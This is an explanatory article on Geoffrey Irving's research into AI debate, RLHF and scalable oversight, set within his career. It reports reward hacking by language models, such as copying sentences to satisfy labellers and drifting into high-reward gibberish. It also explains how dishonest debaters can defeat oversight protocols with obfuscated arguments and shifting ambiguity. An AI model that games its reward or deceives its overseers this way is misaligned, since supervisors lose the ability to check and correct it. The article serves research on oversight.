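# Geoffrey Irving on debate as an alignment method and on safety research in government

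## Geoffrey Irving's career and the problem of supervising capable AI

Geoffrey Irving is a machine learning researcher best known for "AI safety via debate", a 2018 proposal to train AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. He is cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, largely from Berkeley, California. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Before that he was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and some biographies, such as LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, still place him there. People train AI systems by rewarding good answers, but cannot tell which answers are good when the tasks are hard enough. Most of Irving's work since 2017 concerns this problem.

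### A judge weaker than the player

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), Irving describes it as "making the machines do what we want". A standard tool for aligning language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several outputs from a model and pick the one they prefer. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict which output a person would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model saves labour because training can use millions of outputs, and people have time to read only thousands.

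The language model learns to satisfy the reward model, which imitates human raters, who make mistakes. It can therefore score well without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Irving explains this with the board game Go. In June 2026 he asked listeners of 80,000 Hours, a podcast on AI and other large risks, to imagine training a Go program to beat a single opponent of fixed strength. The program soon learns to play bad moves that happen to work against this opponent. Its win rate rises while its play gets worse, and a strong player then beats it easily. Irving was once about a 1-dan amateur, and he said the same thing happens to him if he plays too many weak opponents at a high handicap. He said AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had a similar problem. At one stage its rating from games against itself and its predecessors was apparently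 superhuman, but it then lost badly to a human, and its developers had to change something and try again.

The weak opponent stands for the human supervisor. A rater who cannot follow a long proof or a large piece of software will approve some bad work, and training pushes the model towards whatever that rater approves. In Go, the developers can replace a weak opponent with a stronger player, but they may have no stronger supervisor to turn to once a system is better than every human at a task.

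Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge directly, usually with help from AI. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), a podcast interview, Irving described the problem as one of length. A model might read a hundred terabytes of data before answering a question, and its full reasons would then be far too long for anyone to check. The aim is a procedure that shows a person the few most important parts, chosen so that checking them is enough.

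Many safety researchers worry that a model will ignore any such procedure and deceive its supervisors. Irving acknowledged that he mostly assumes models can be made to roughly follow the procedure, and that he works on making it tolerant of human error. His programme could therefore succeed completely and still depend on someone else solving deception. He also accepted an objection from the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that a technique for getting powerful behaviour out of weak human signals also makes AI more capable, and may speed up the arrival of the systems it is meant to make safe. Irving answered that he saw no way to solve the problem by working on deception alone, and that he had chosen to accept the trade-off.

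### From simulation to theorem proving

Irving came to AI from physics simulation. He earned a PhD in computer science at Stanford, and the selected papers on his website include methods for simulating large bodies of water (2006), soft solids that keep their volume as they deform (2007) and cloth made of up to two million triangles (2008). He worked at Pixar and Weta Digital and has screen credits on *Ratatouille*, *WALL•E*, *Up* and *Tintin*.

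He later solved Pentago, a two-player game in which each player places a marble and then twists a quarter of the board. His program worked backwards from finished positions through 3.0 × 10¹⁵ states, which took four hours on 98,304 threads of a supercomputer. *Pentago is a first player win* reports the result. Irving afterwards trained fairly small neural networks to predict his stored results for the opening. They did worse than he had expected, and he suspects that much of the game has no pattern for a network to learn.

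At Google Brain, a research group in Google, Irving was one of many coauthors on the papers that introduced TensorFlow, Google's software for training neural networks. He also co-led a theorem-proving project on how to combine calculation with the kind of pattern recognition that neural networks are good at.

An automated theorem prover applies fixed logical rules to a set of known facts until it reaches the statement its user wants. If the user supplies too many facts, the number of possible derivations explodes. Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016), in *DeepMath*, a paper with Irving among its authors, trained neural networks to choose which facts to supply, a task known as premise selection. They used the Mizar Mathematical Library, a collection of about 58,000 theorems that people had written out in full formal detail. The method ran as follows:

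- One network turned the statement to be proved into a list of numbers, and another did the same for a known fact.
- A third network took both lists and estimated the probability that the fact would help. It learned this from proofs that automated provers had already found.
- The system ranked all earlier facts in the library by that probability. It gave the top 16 to an existing prover called E, then the top 32, and so on up to 1,024, until E found a proof or the list ran out.

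Rare symbols were a problem because about 60% of the words in the library occur fewer than ten times, which gives a network little to learn from. The team therefore represented each symbol by the numbers that an earlier network had computed for the statement defining it, so that even a rare symbol's representation included information from its definition.

With the best combination of networks, E proved 67.9% of 2,742 test theorems, against 65.1% with an older method that relied on hand-designed features. This small gain grew when E received only 16 facts (30.5% against 24.6%), which is where good selection matters most. The networks also helped prove some theorems that the older method missed, and one network and the older method together covered 74.25%. Two of the models led to 823 proofs of theorems that no automated prover had managed before. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving*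 (2024) counts the paper among the seminal works on premise selection.

A year later, Loos, Irving and colleagues (2017) added a neural network to the prover E in *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*. E keeps a pile of statements it has not yet processed. At each step it takes one, derives what follows from it and the statements already processed, and adds the results to the pile. The success of the search depends largely on which statement E takes next. The network learned from finished proofs to estimate whether a statement would be needed.

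The network was so slow that E could have taken hundreds or thousands of ordinary steps in the time it took to score one statement. The team alternated the network's choices with E's own rules of thumb for 20 minutes, then switched the network off and let E run alone for another 10. Of the library's theorems that had no automated proof, they proved 7.36% across all the variants they tried, which raised the share with an automated proof from 56% to 59%. A slower network proved fewer of these theorems than a faster one, even though it predicted more accurately on test data. By 2026 AI was settling open research problems. In the post announcing its founding, Resolution cited the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

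AlphaGo divides the work in the same way. A network suggests promising moves, and an explicit search through possible continuations tests them. When Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, his colleague Paul Christiano was already sketching alignment schemes in which language models break a hard question into easier ones. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the worry was that spelled-out reasoning would be too slow and strong models would end up thinking in some other way. AlphaGo was evidence against this, because it had become the world's strongest Go player by combining explicit reasoning with learned intuition. He said this gave the group "emotional licence" to build alignment methods around reasoning in language, and the debate proposal followed in 2018.

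An obvious weakness of the analogy is that people have only their opinions to judge reasoning in ordinary language, whereas the rules of Go determine who won and a formal proof can be checked for validity.

### Human ratings as a training signal

Irving led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and later the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he recalls in *Why I joined AISI*. At both he studied how well people perform as referees. Two of his OpenAI colleagues had tried to run RLHF on language in the summer of 2017 and failed. Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), with Irving as last author, got it to work on GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

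Hired labellers saw a prompt *x* with four possible continuations and picked the best. The reward model *r* gave each continuation a score, and training adjusted it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, where *b* is the continuation they picked:

P(*b*) = exp *r*(*x*, *y_b*) / Σ_i exp *r*(*x*, *y_i*)

The team then trained the language model to maximise a modified reward:

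R(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

Here ρ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term penalizes the new model for producing text that the original was unlikely to produce. Without it, the model drifted into gibberish that received high reward, a clear example of reward hacking.

The method worked well for simple matters of style. After only 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Summaries were harder to judge. With 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries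 to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% of the time for news.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy without mentioning copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each of the two datasets, the copying model had 26 accurate summaries in one and 29 in the other, while models that paraphrased more did far worse. But accuracy cannot explain why labellers ranked copied sentences above good human summaries. Second, the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying because it was quick, and that the model had learned to pass this check. Agreement was also low. On four-way choices, where chance would give 25%, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and labellers agreed with one another 38% of the time on cheerful text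 and 46% on Reddit summaries.

An accident during the project shows how closely such training follows its signal. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model stayed fluent but learned to produce whatever labellers liked least. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model was producing only that kind of text.

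If raters take shortcuts because checking is hard, one response is to make checking easier. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that searched Google, read a document it found and answered the question with a supporting quotation. A special syntax forced the quotation to match the document word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and DeepMind trained the model on those judgements. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and 67% of the time on a selection from ELI5, which asks for longer explanations.

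An answer can pass both tests and still be false, because a source may be wrong or a quotation may leave out what matters. When Filan asked on AXRP how often this happened, Irving said he thought it was rare but had no figure. Filan also pointed out that the training appears to reward a model for finding the most convincing evidence for whatever answer it has already given. Irving replied that a single quotation was never meant to be enough, and that the plan was to let a second model respond with its own quotations. GopherCite was a component for debate, in which arguments must eventually rest on facts a person can check.

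For Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese and colleagues split the question for raters in a different way. They wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats and on pretending to be human. Some raters chose the better of several replies. Others picked a rule, tried to trick the model into breaking it and recorded whether they had succeeded. Each kind of judgement trained its own reward model. People who tried to make the finished system break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, and on factual questions the evidence it cited supported its answer 78% of the time. Raters seem to give more useful answers to narrow questions than to a general "which is better?". But their answers still don't reveal faults that show up only across many conversations, such as a bias in whom the model tends to describe favourably, and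 Glaese and colleagues found biases of that sort. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that the good behaviour also didn't carry over to poetry.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Irving and colleagues, compared two ways of training a model on school-level problems. Outcome-based feedback rewards a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning, while process-based feedback has people mark each step. The two led to about the same share of correct answers, and outcome-based feedback needed less labelling. To reason soundly, though, the model needed either step-by-step marking or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. The best methods cut the share of wrong final answers from 16.8% in earlier work to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The second reduction matters more for oversight,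 because a supervisor who sees only final answers cannot tell which correct ones rest on faulty reasoning. But marking the steps requires a supervisor who can follow them, and someone who can follow school arithmetic may not be able to follow research mathematics.

Irving's other DeepMind papers of the period dealt with either model failures or engineering. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) and two taxonomies of language-model risks set out what could go wrong, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) covered how to benchmark language models for harmful text. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write large numbers of questions meant to provoke bad answers from another. In a paper with Adam Gleave, Irving tried to estimate when a reward model's scores are uncertain. The engineering papers included RETRO, a language model that looks up passages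 in a database of trillions of words and word fragments as it writes, and speculative sampling, which speeds up a large model's output by having a small model draft text for it to check.

Irving accepted a job at AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024, according to his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*. He was a research director and then chief scientist until he left in 2026 to start Resolution.

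## The 2018 debate game and the first tests with human debaters

Irving and his OpenAI colleagues Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The paper compares the two debaters to expert witnesses in front of a jury. The jurors could not have analysed the evidence themselves, but they may be able to tell which expert has the better case.

### How the game works

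In a debate, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the transcript and picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Both agents can be copies of one neural network, which learns by playing against itself, as later versions of AlphaGo did. As in RLHF, a reward model can learn to predict the human judge's decisions and replace the judge during training.

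The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which had not occurred to you. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bob wins and you go to Bali. You have heard almost nothing about either place. But if Alice is good at the game, she chose the objection most likely to win, so its failure is evidence that her other objections would have failed too. A really good Alice would have foreseen the reply about expedited passports, so the example may mislead readers about skilled play, as Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, pointed out.

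The proposal assumes that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a lie has to fit every fact the judge can check and an opponent needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. The OpenAI team tried this informally with a photograph, hidden from the judge, of a cat or a dog. The debaters could describe the picture and draw rectangles to mark where things were, and each could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully points to the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. The honest player usually won, though this may be partly because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, and an AI system might not have that difficulty.

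The rules differ from those of a debating club. The agents may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. One proven flaw loses the debate, however good the rest of the case is, so a short debate can settle a dispute about a very long piece of work. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of two agents that each write a 300-page book. If one hides a malicious argument in the middle, the other only has to point to it.

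### Why one debate can stand for many

Part of the case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they need. The theoretical argument assumes that the judge is a fast program that never makes a mistake, rather than a human. If one agent gives this judge an answer and the judge checks it alone, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as drawing up a school timetable without clashes. If two agents debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

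Suppose Alice and Bob debate for ten rounds, speaking alternately and choosing between two possible statements each time, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible debates. If Alice's claim is right, she can win whatever Bob says, and if it is wrong, Bob can win whatever she says. If both play perfectly, the judge can therefore read one debate of ten statements and reach the same verdict as someone who had worked through all 1,024. To prove her case alone in writing, Alice would need a reply to everything Bob might say, which means covering 2⁵ = 32 debates. With 100 rounds, the written proof would cover about 10¹⁵ debates, while the judge of a live debate would read only 100 statements.

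Debate can check a long computation in a similar way. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a computation with a million steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half has the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after about 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong, and that the judge has limited time but makes no errors. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and real people make errors. Irving and his coauthors also had no guarantee that training would reach perfect play. For instance, two honest agents might forget how to expose lies, and one of them could then profit from lying again. They also lacked a good method for simulations that involve chance. Alice could pick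 each random event to suit herself, so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely unlikely.

### A test on handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so the team used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network, trained beforehand to recognise a digit from six non-black pixels picked at random. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit, and the other for a false digit that it had to name at the start. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

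With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The test was demanding because the team played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any of them succeeded. In these games, the liar had to name a digit in advance. When any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar instead, the honest side's success fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

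The test shows that a weak judge can learn more from evidence picked by two opponents than from random evidence, even if one of them is trying to deceive. It shows little about arguments in language, because the debaters could choose pixels but could not lie about them. The debaters also didn't learn to play. A search program chose their moves by trying 10,000 continuations before each one, with full access to the judge, which is impossible with a human judge.

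Most of the lies that fooled this simple judge claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not point to a dark area where an 8 would have a stroke.

### Amplification and the early critics

Debate grew out of amplification, an earlier scheme of Christiano's. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. A model learns to imitate the result and then serves as a better assistant. In recursive reward modelling, a further variant, AI assistants help people evaluate a stronger system's work. People use those evaluations to train the stronger system, which can then help evaluate the next one.

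Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had imagined one model explaining an answer, another explaining the explanation, and so on without end, which seemed hopelessly inefficient. AlphaGo's success gave him the idea of training each model to find flaws in the previous one's output. This turns the series into a two-player game, which machine learning is good at.

Debate and amplification are about equally powerful in theory. Amplification needs every sub-answer to be right, while in debate the opponent picks the sub-answer most likely to be wrong and the two sides argue only about that one. Irving leaned towards debate because the agents look for the flaws, which he thought was "cognitively kinder" to the humans. He gave the example of employers who respond differently to identical CVs depending on whether the name sounds white or black. If the people splitting up a hiring question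 never think to ask about the name, amplification carries their bias into the answer, but a debater could win by pointing out the bias. Debates can also be shorter. To defeat a bad holiday suggestion, an opponent names one better place, whereas amplification has to compare *n* places in about log₂ *n* stages.

Irving also saw a case for amplification. If Alice claims that there are no black swans, and exactly one exists, debate reaches the right answer only if Bob can find the swan.

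Statistical claims were also difficult to debate. To settle the average height of eight billion people, the debaters would have to keep halving the population, which takes about 33 rounds. Irving's solution was to pick one person at random and penalise the claim by the square of its difference from that person's height, because the true average minimises the expected penalty. He had no comparable solution for hunches that come from seeing a lot of data, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

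Wei Dai thought debate would be about as difficult as amplification, for many of the same reasons. The 2018 proposal kept statements short partly for safety, since a single short sentence is unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. Dai objected that when the task is to write software, short debates favour qualities that are easy to argue for, such as speed, over good design. Irving accepted this, but said it could also be described as favouring answers people can be confident in.

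Dai also worried about answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. An honest Alice will be a little overconfident on some points and underconfident on others. Bob can study half of them closely and attack the one where she was most overconfident. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this, but he was not convinced that debate would protect judges from manipulation.

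### People in every role

Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that even before capable AI debaters existed, researchers could study whether people judge debates well enough. In such a study, two people play the debaters, one assigned to lie, and a third judges.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would improve the answers of a judge who drops a bias when someone points it out, but worsen those of a judge who likes having it confirmed. They thought there might be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. They called this an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's forecasting research who predicted world events better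 than many professionals, but there might not be enough of them. In a 2018 talk, Askell said that training could require tens of millions of short interactions with people.

Good experiments are hard to design. The researchers must know the true answer without the judge knowing it, and the false answer must be plausible. The full argument must be too long for one debater to write out. The liar must also be skilled, since beating a clumsy liar proves little. In one informal trial about a question in theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the judge picked the liar. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout. UK AISI later drew on the paper for its own list of research problems in cognitive science.

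### Judges who err systematically

If judges make random mistakes, researchers can ask several people and take a majority vote, but this doesn't work for mistakes that most people share. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

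Irving proposed a partial remedy in a 2025 post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumed that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions, and he may replace the human's answer to any marked question with whatever he likes. His only constraint is:

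Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ

Here *R*(*x*) = 1 means Bob has marked question *x*. If ε is 1%, Alice's argument has to hold up even if Bob overwrites 1% of the answers in the way that hurts her most. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when some argument for her claim holds up against any set of errors of that size.

Choosing μ is a serious problem. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could steer towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. A rule covering every possible question is also far too large to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance.

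A commenter added that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the debate, which might leave Alice unable to defend many true claims. The same commenter asked how to measure ε on questions without known answers. Someone suggested in reply that developers raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. That would base the safety margin on the highest ε that still allows progress, and people's real error rate may well be higher.

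### The physics debates

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't, and one debater defended a wrong answer. *Writeup* describes the work Barnes, Christiano and colleagues did in the second half of 2019. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

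Free-form debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The liar dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and kept returning to the most persuasive part of the case. Barnes and her colleagues found and fixed a series of such flaws:

- To prevent evasion, they split the debate into rounds. Each debater makes a few claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single objection. The last and narrowest round decides the winner.
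- Liars then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so water spills over. The ice alone does displace more, but water spills only if the ice and air together do. The liar switched between these meanings depending on which half of the argument came under attack. The team introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit.
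- Some liars made only true claims that added up to a misleading impression. New rules let the opponent challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion.
- If the true probability of something is 98%, a liar who states 99.99% looks better 98% of the time. The team replaced win-or-lose scoring with a rule under which the rare miss costs more than the frequent small gains bring in.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that this went quickly until the team found another flaw and "stuck on that one".

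### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. If one step in a 100-step argument is false, the honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If they challenge a step at random, it will be true 99 times in 100, and the dishonest debater will win. The judge would have to check 90 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the error, and debate was supposed to make that much checking unnecessary.

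The judge can't reject all long arguments, because an honest expert may also need 100 steps, all of them true. A liar can then insist that one of the steps is false without saying which. Whether or not the long argument is sound, the judge sees a complicated argument, an opponent who can't identify a false step, and spot checks that almost always find no error.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the liar picks a statement *A* that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, but neither debater knows which. The liar then splits each assertion in a similar way with a new uncertain statement. That gives four claims, still with exactly one false, and after seven rounds of splitting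 there are 128. Halving allowed Bob to find one bad step in a million, but it doesn't help an honest debater who has no idea which half to choose.

Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were not obviously tidier. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument worked out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater. But the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors in the obfuscated arguments, so it is unclear how often those arguments would work against them.

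The result removes most of the advantage that debate had in the theorem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate is trustworthy only for problems in a class called MA. These are roughly the problems where a judge who can use random numbers can check a written proof. MA is close to NP, the class the judge could already handle without debate. Debate still works for arguments short enough to check and for those that fail only if many steps are wrong. For example, if a 100-step argument could reach a false conclusion only when at least 20 steps were wrong, checking ten random steps would expose a false conclusion about 90% of the time.

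Irving thinks that, because of the same problem, wrong answers can come "out of any scalable oversight method". These methods rely on an AI system to show people why an answer is right or wrong, and the system may be much better at producing evidence for a claim than at finding evidence against it. In amplification, someone can split a question into parts, some of which the model can't answer. A bad split that leads to a wrong answer can look just like a good split that leads to a right one until someone checks the whole tree of questions.

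A more capable AI system would find more errors, but it could also construct arguments whose errors are harder to find. Experiments on current models may not reveal this problem. Irving said in 2026 that the models' accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns of back-and-forth, which is probably too soon for a long obfuscated argument to develop.

Barnes and Christiano saw two possible ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted kind of argument whose flaws debaters reliably find, or for reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without requiring an argument for each answer. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, takes the first approach.

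## Later debate protocols and how debate has fared in tests

The 2018 theorem assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for a large class of problems. In this protocol, the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocol is called doubly efficient because the judge also does very little work.

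### Writing out every step

One of their examples is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives an AI system a plan: find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and statistically combine the results of the rest. Much of this is mechanical, but someone has to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the plan as a computer program that can put questions to an oracle, which stands for human judgement and returns answers without showing how it reached them.

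Suppose the plan takes *T* steps. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all *T* steps, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Honest debaters only have to carry out the plan, which takes work roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large *T* is.

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the full protocol works with probabilities:

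1. At each step that needs human judgement, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer counts as yes, and the debate moves on.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many raters. If Alice said 75% and close to 75% of them answer yes, she wins. Otherwise Bob wins.
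4. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

The shared random number fixes a gap in the 2018 proposal, which let Alice pick each chance event to suit herself. As long as one debater chooses a number at random, the other can't control the sum.

There is still a way to cheat. Over *T* steps, Alice could shade every probability by about 1/*T*, which is too little for raters to notice but may be enough to change the final answer. The theorem therefore covers only plans that limit how far such errors add up:

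|P(*M* says yes with *O*) − P(*M* says yes with *O′*)| < *K* · max |P(*O* says yes) − P(*O′* says yes)|

Here *M* is the plan, *O* is real human judgement, *O′* is any other set of answer probabilities, and the maximum runs over all questions. If no answer's probability shifts by more than 0.1 percentage points, the final probability shifts by less than *K* times 0.1 percentage points. For such plans, an honest Alice convinces the judge of a true claim at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest Alice gets a false one accepted at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with *T*, so the protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below √*T*.

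Although the number of human judgements is fixed, a single challenge takes millions of them with the constants in the published protocol, even when *K* is 1. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than needed in practice. The team also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, mainly to learn Lean.

The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, whose steps are claims that neither debater can settle, but does not solve the problem they pose. It requires Alice to write out every step in a form that a person could judge, so Bob can check each one. To defend software under these rules, Alice would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any criticism Bob might raise. A very capable system may reach answers for which such a record does not exist or would be impossibly long. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can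 predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are right.

Complexity theorists already had ways for a weak verifier to check the claims of one powerful prover without an opponent. These methods need a precise mathematical definition of the task, and nobody has one for human judgement. The main theorems behind them become false once the computation can consult a black box. Theorists say that a result "relativises" if it stays true when everyone can consult the same black box, and Irving wrote about this requirement in a June 2025 post, *The need to relativise in debate*. Competition between two debaters is one way to meet it, but *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols with a single prover for computations that consult a black box.

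### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims into parts, so that the debaters spell out only a small fraction of the full argument. In the older game, Bob had to pick the part that was false. Now he is an estimator, who only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice, the prover, picks which part to pursue:

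1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws a set of true-or-false values from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would follow. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she predicted, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
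5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new main claim, and the process repeats.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

Alice's reward in each round, which is also Bob's loss, is:

reward = *a* (*m* − *p*) / ρ^*k*

Here *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and *m* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if not. Alice's prediction *a* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The round number *k* counts down to 0, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Alice also gets a small starting reward if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

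In the 100-step argument with one false step that neither debater can find, Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. These numbers are consistent with his opening claim that the argument fails, and Alice now has to gain from an error in them. She will almost certainly pick a true step, which Bob gave a 99% chance of being true, so he is off by one percentage point and she gains very little, whereas under the older rules he would almost always have lost. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point.

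A real example comes from number theory, where a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains one. Both debaters know that she is wrong, but neither knows which range to challenge. Bob can now assign some of his doubt to each range.

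Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two bounds for a debate with *d* levels of splitting:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to P(her answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. He can make η smaller by computing more, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does.

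Lying therefore lowers Alice's expected reward. If she commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply, she does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. This result holds on average, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

"Moderately more" depends on keeping *q* small, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*). This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 10⁹⁰ for a hundred, so in practice Alice would have to split a 100-step argument in several stages. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. Whether ordinary training would find him is an open question.

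### Honest arguments that look fragile

Bob can use the same trick against an honest argument. If all 100 steps are true, he can claim that exactly one is false, and he is again off by only one percentage point on each. Alice knows he is completely wrong about the conclusion, but she can collect only a tiny reward for it.

The theorem deals with this by requiring stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

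P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

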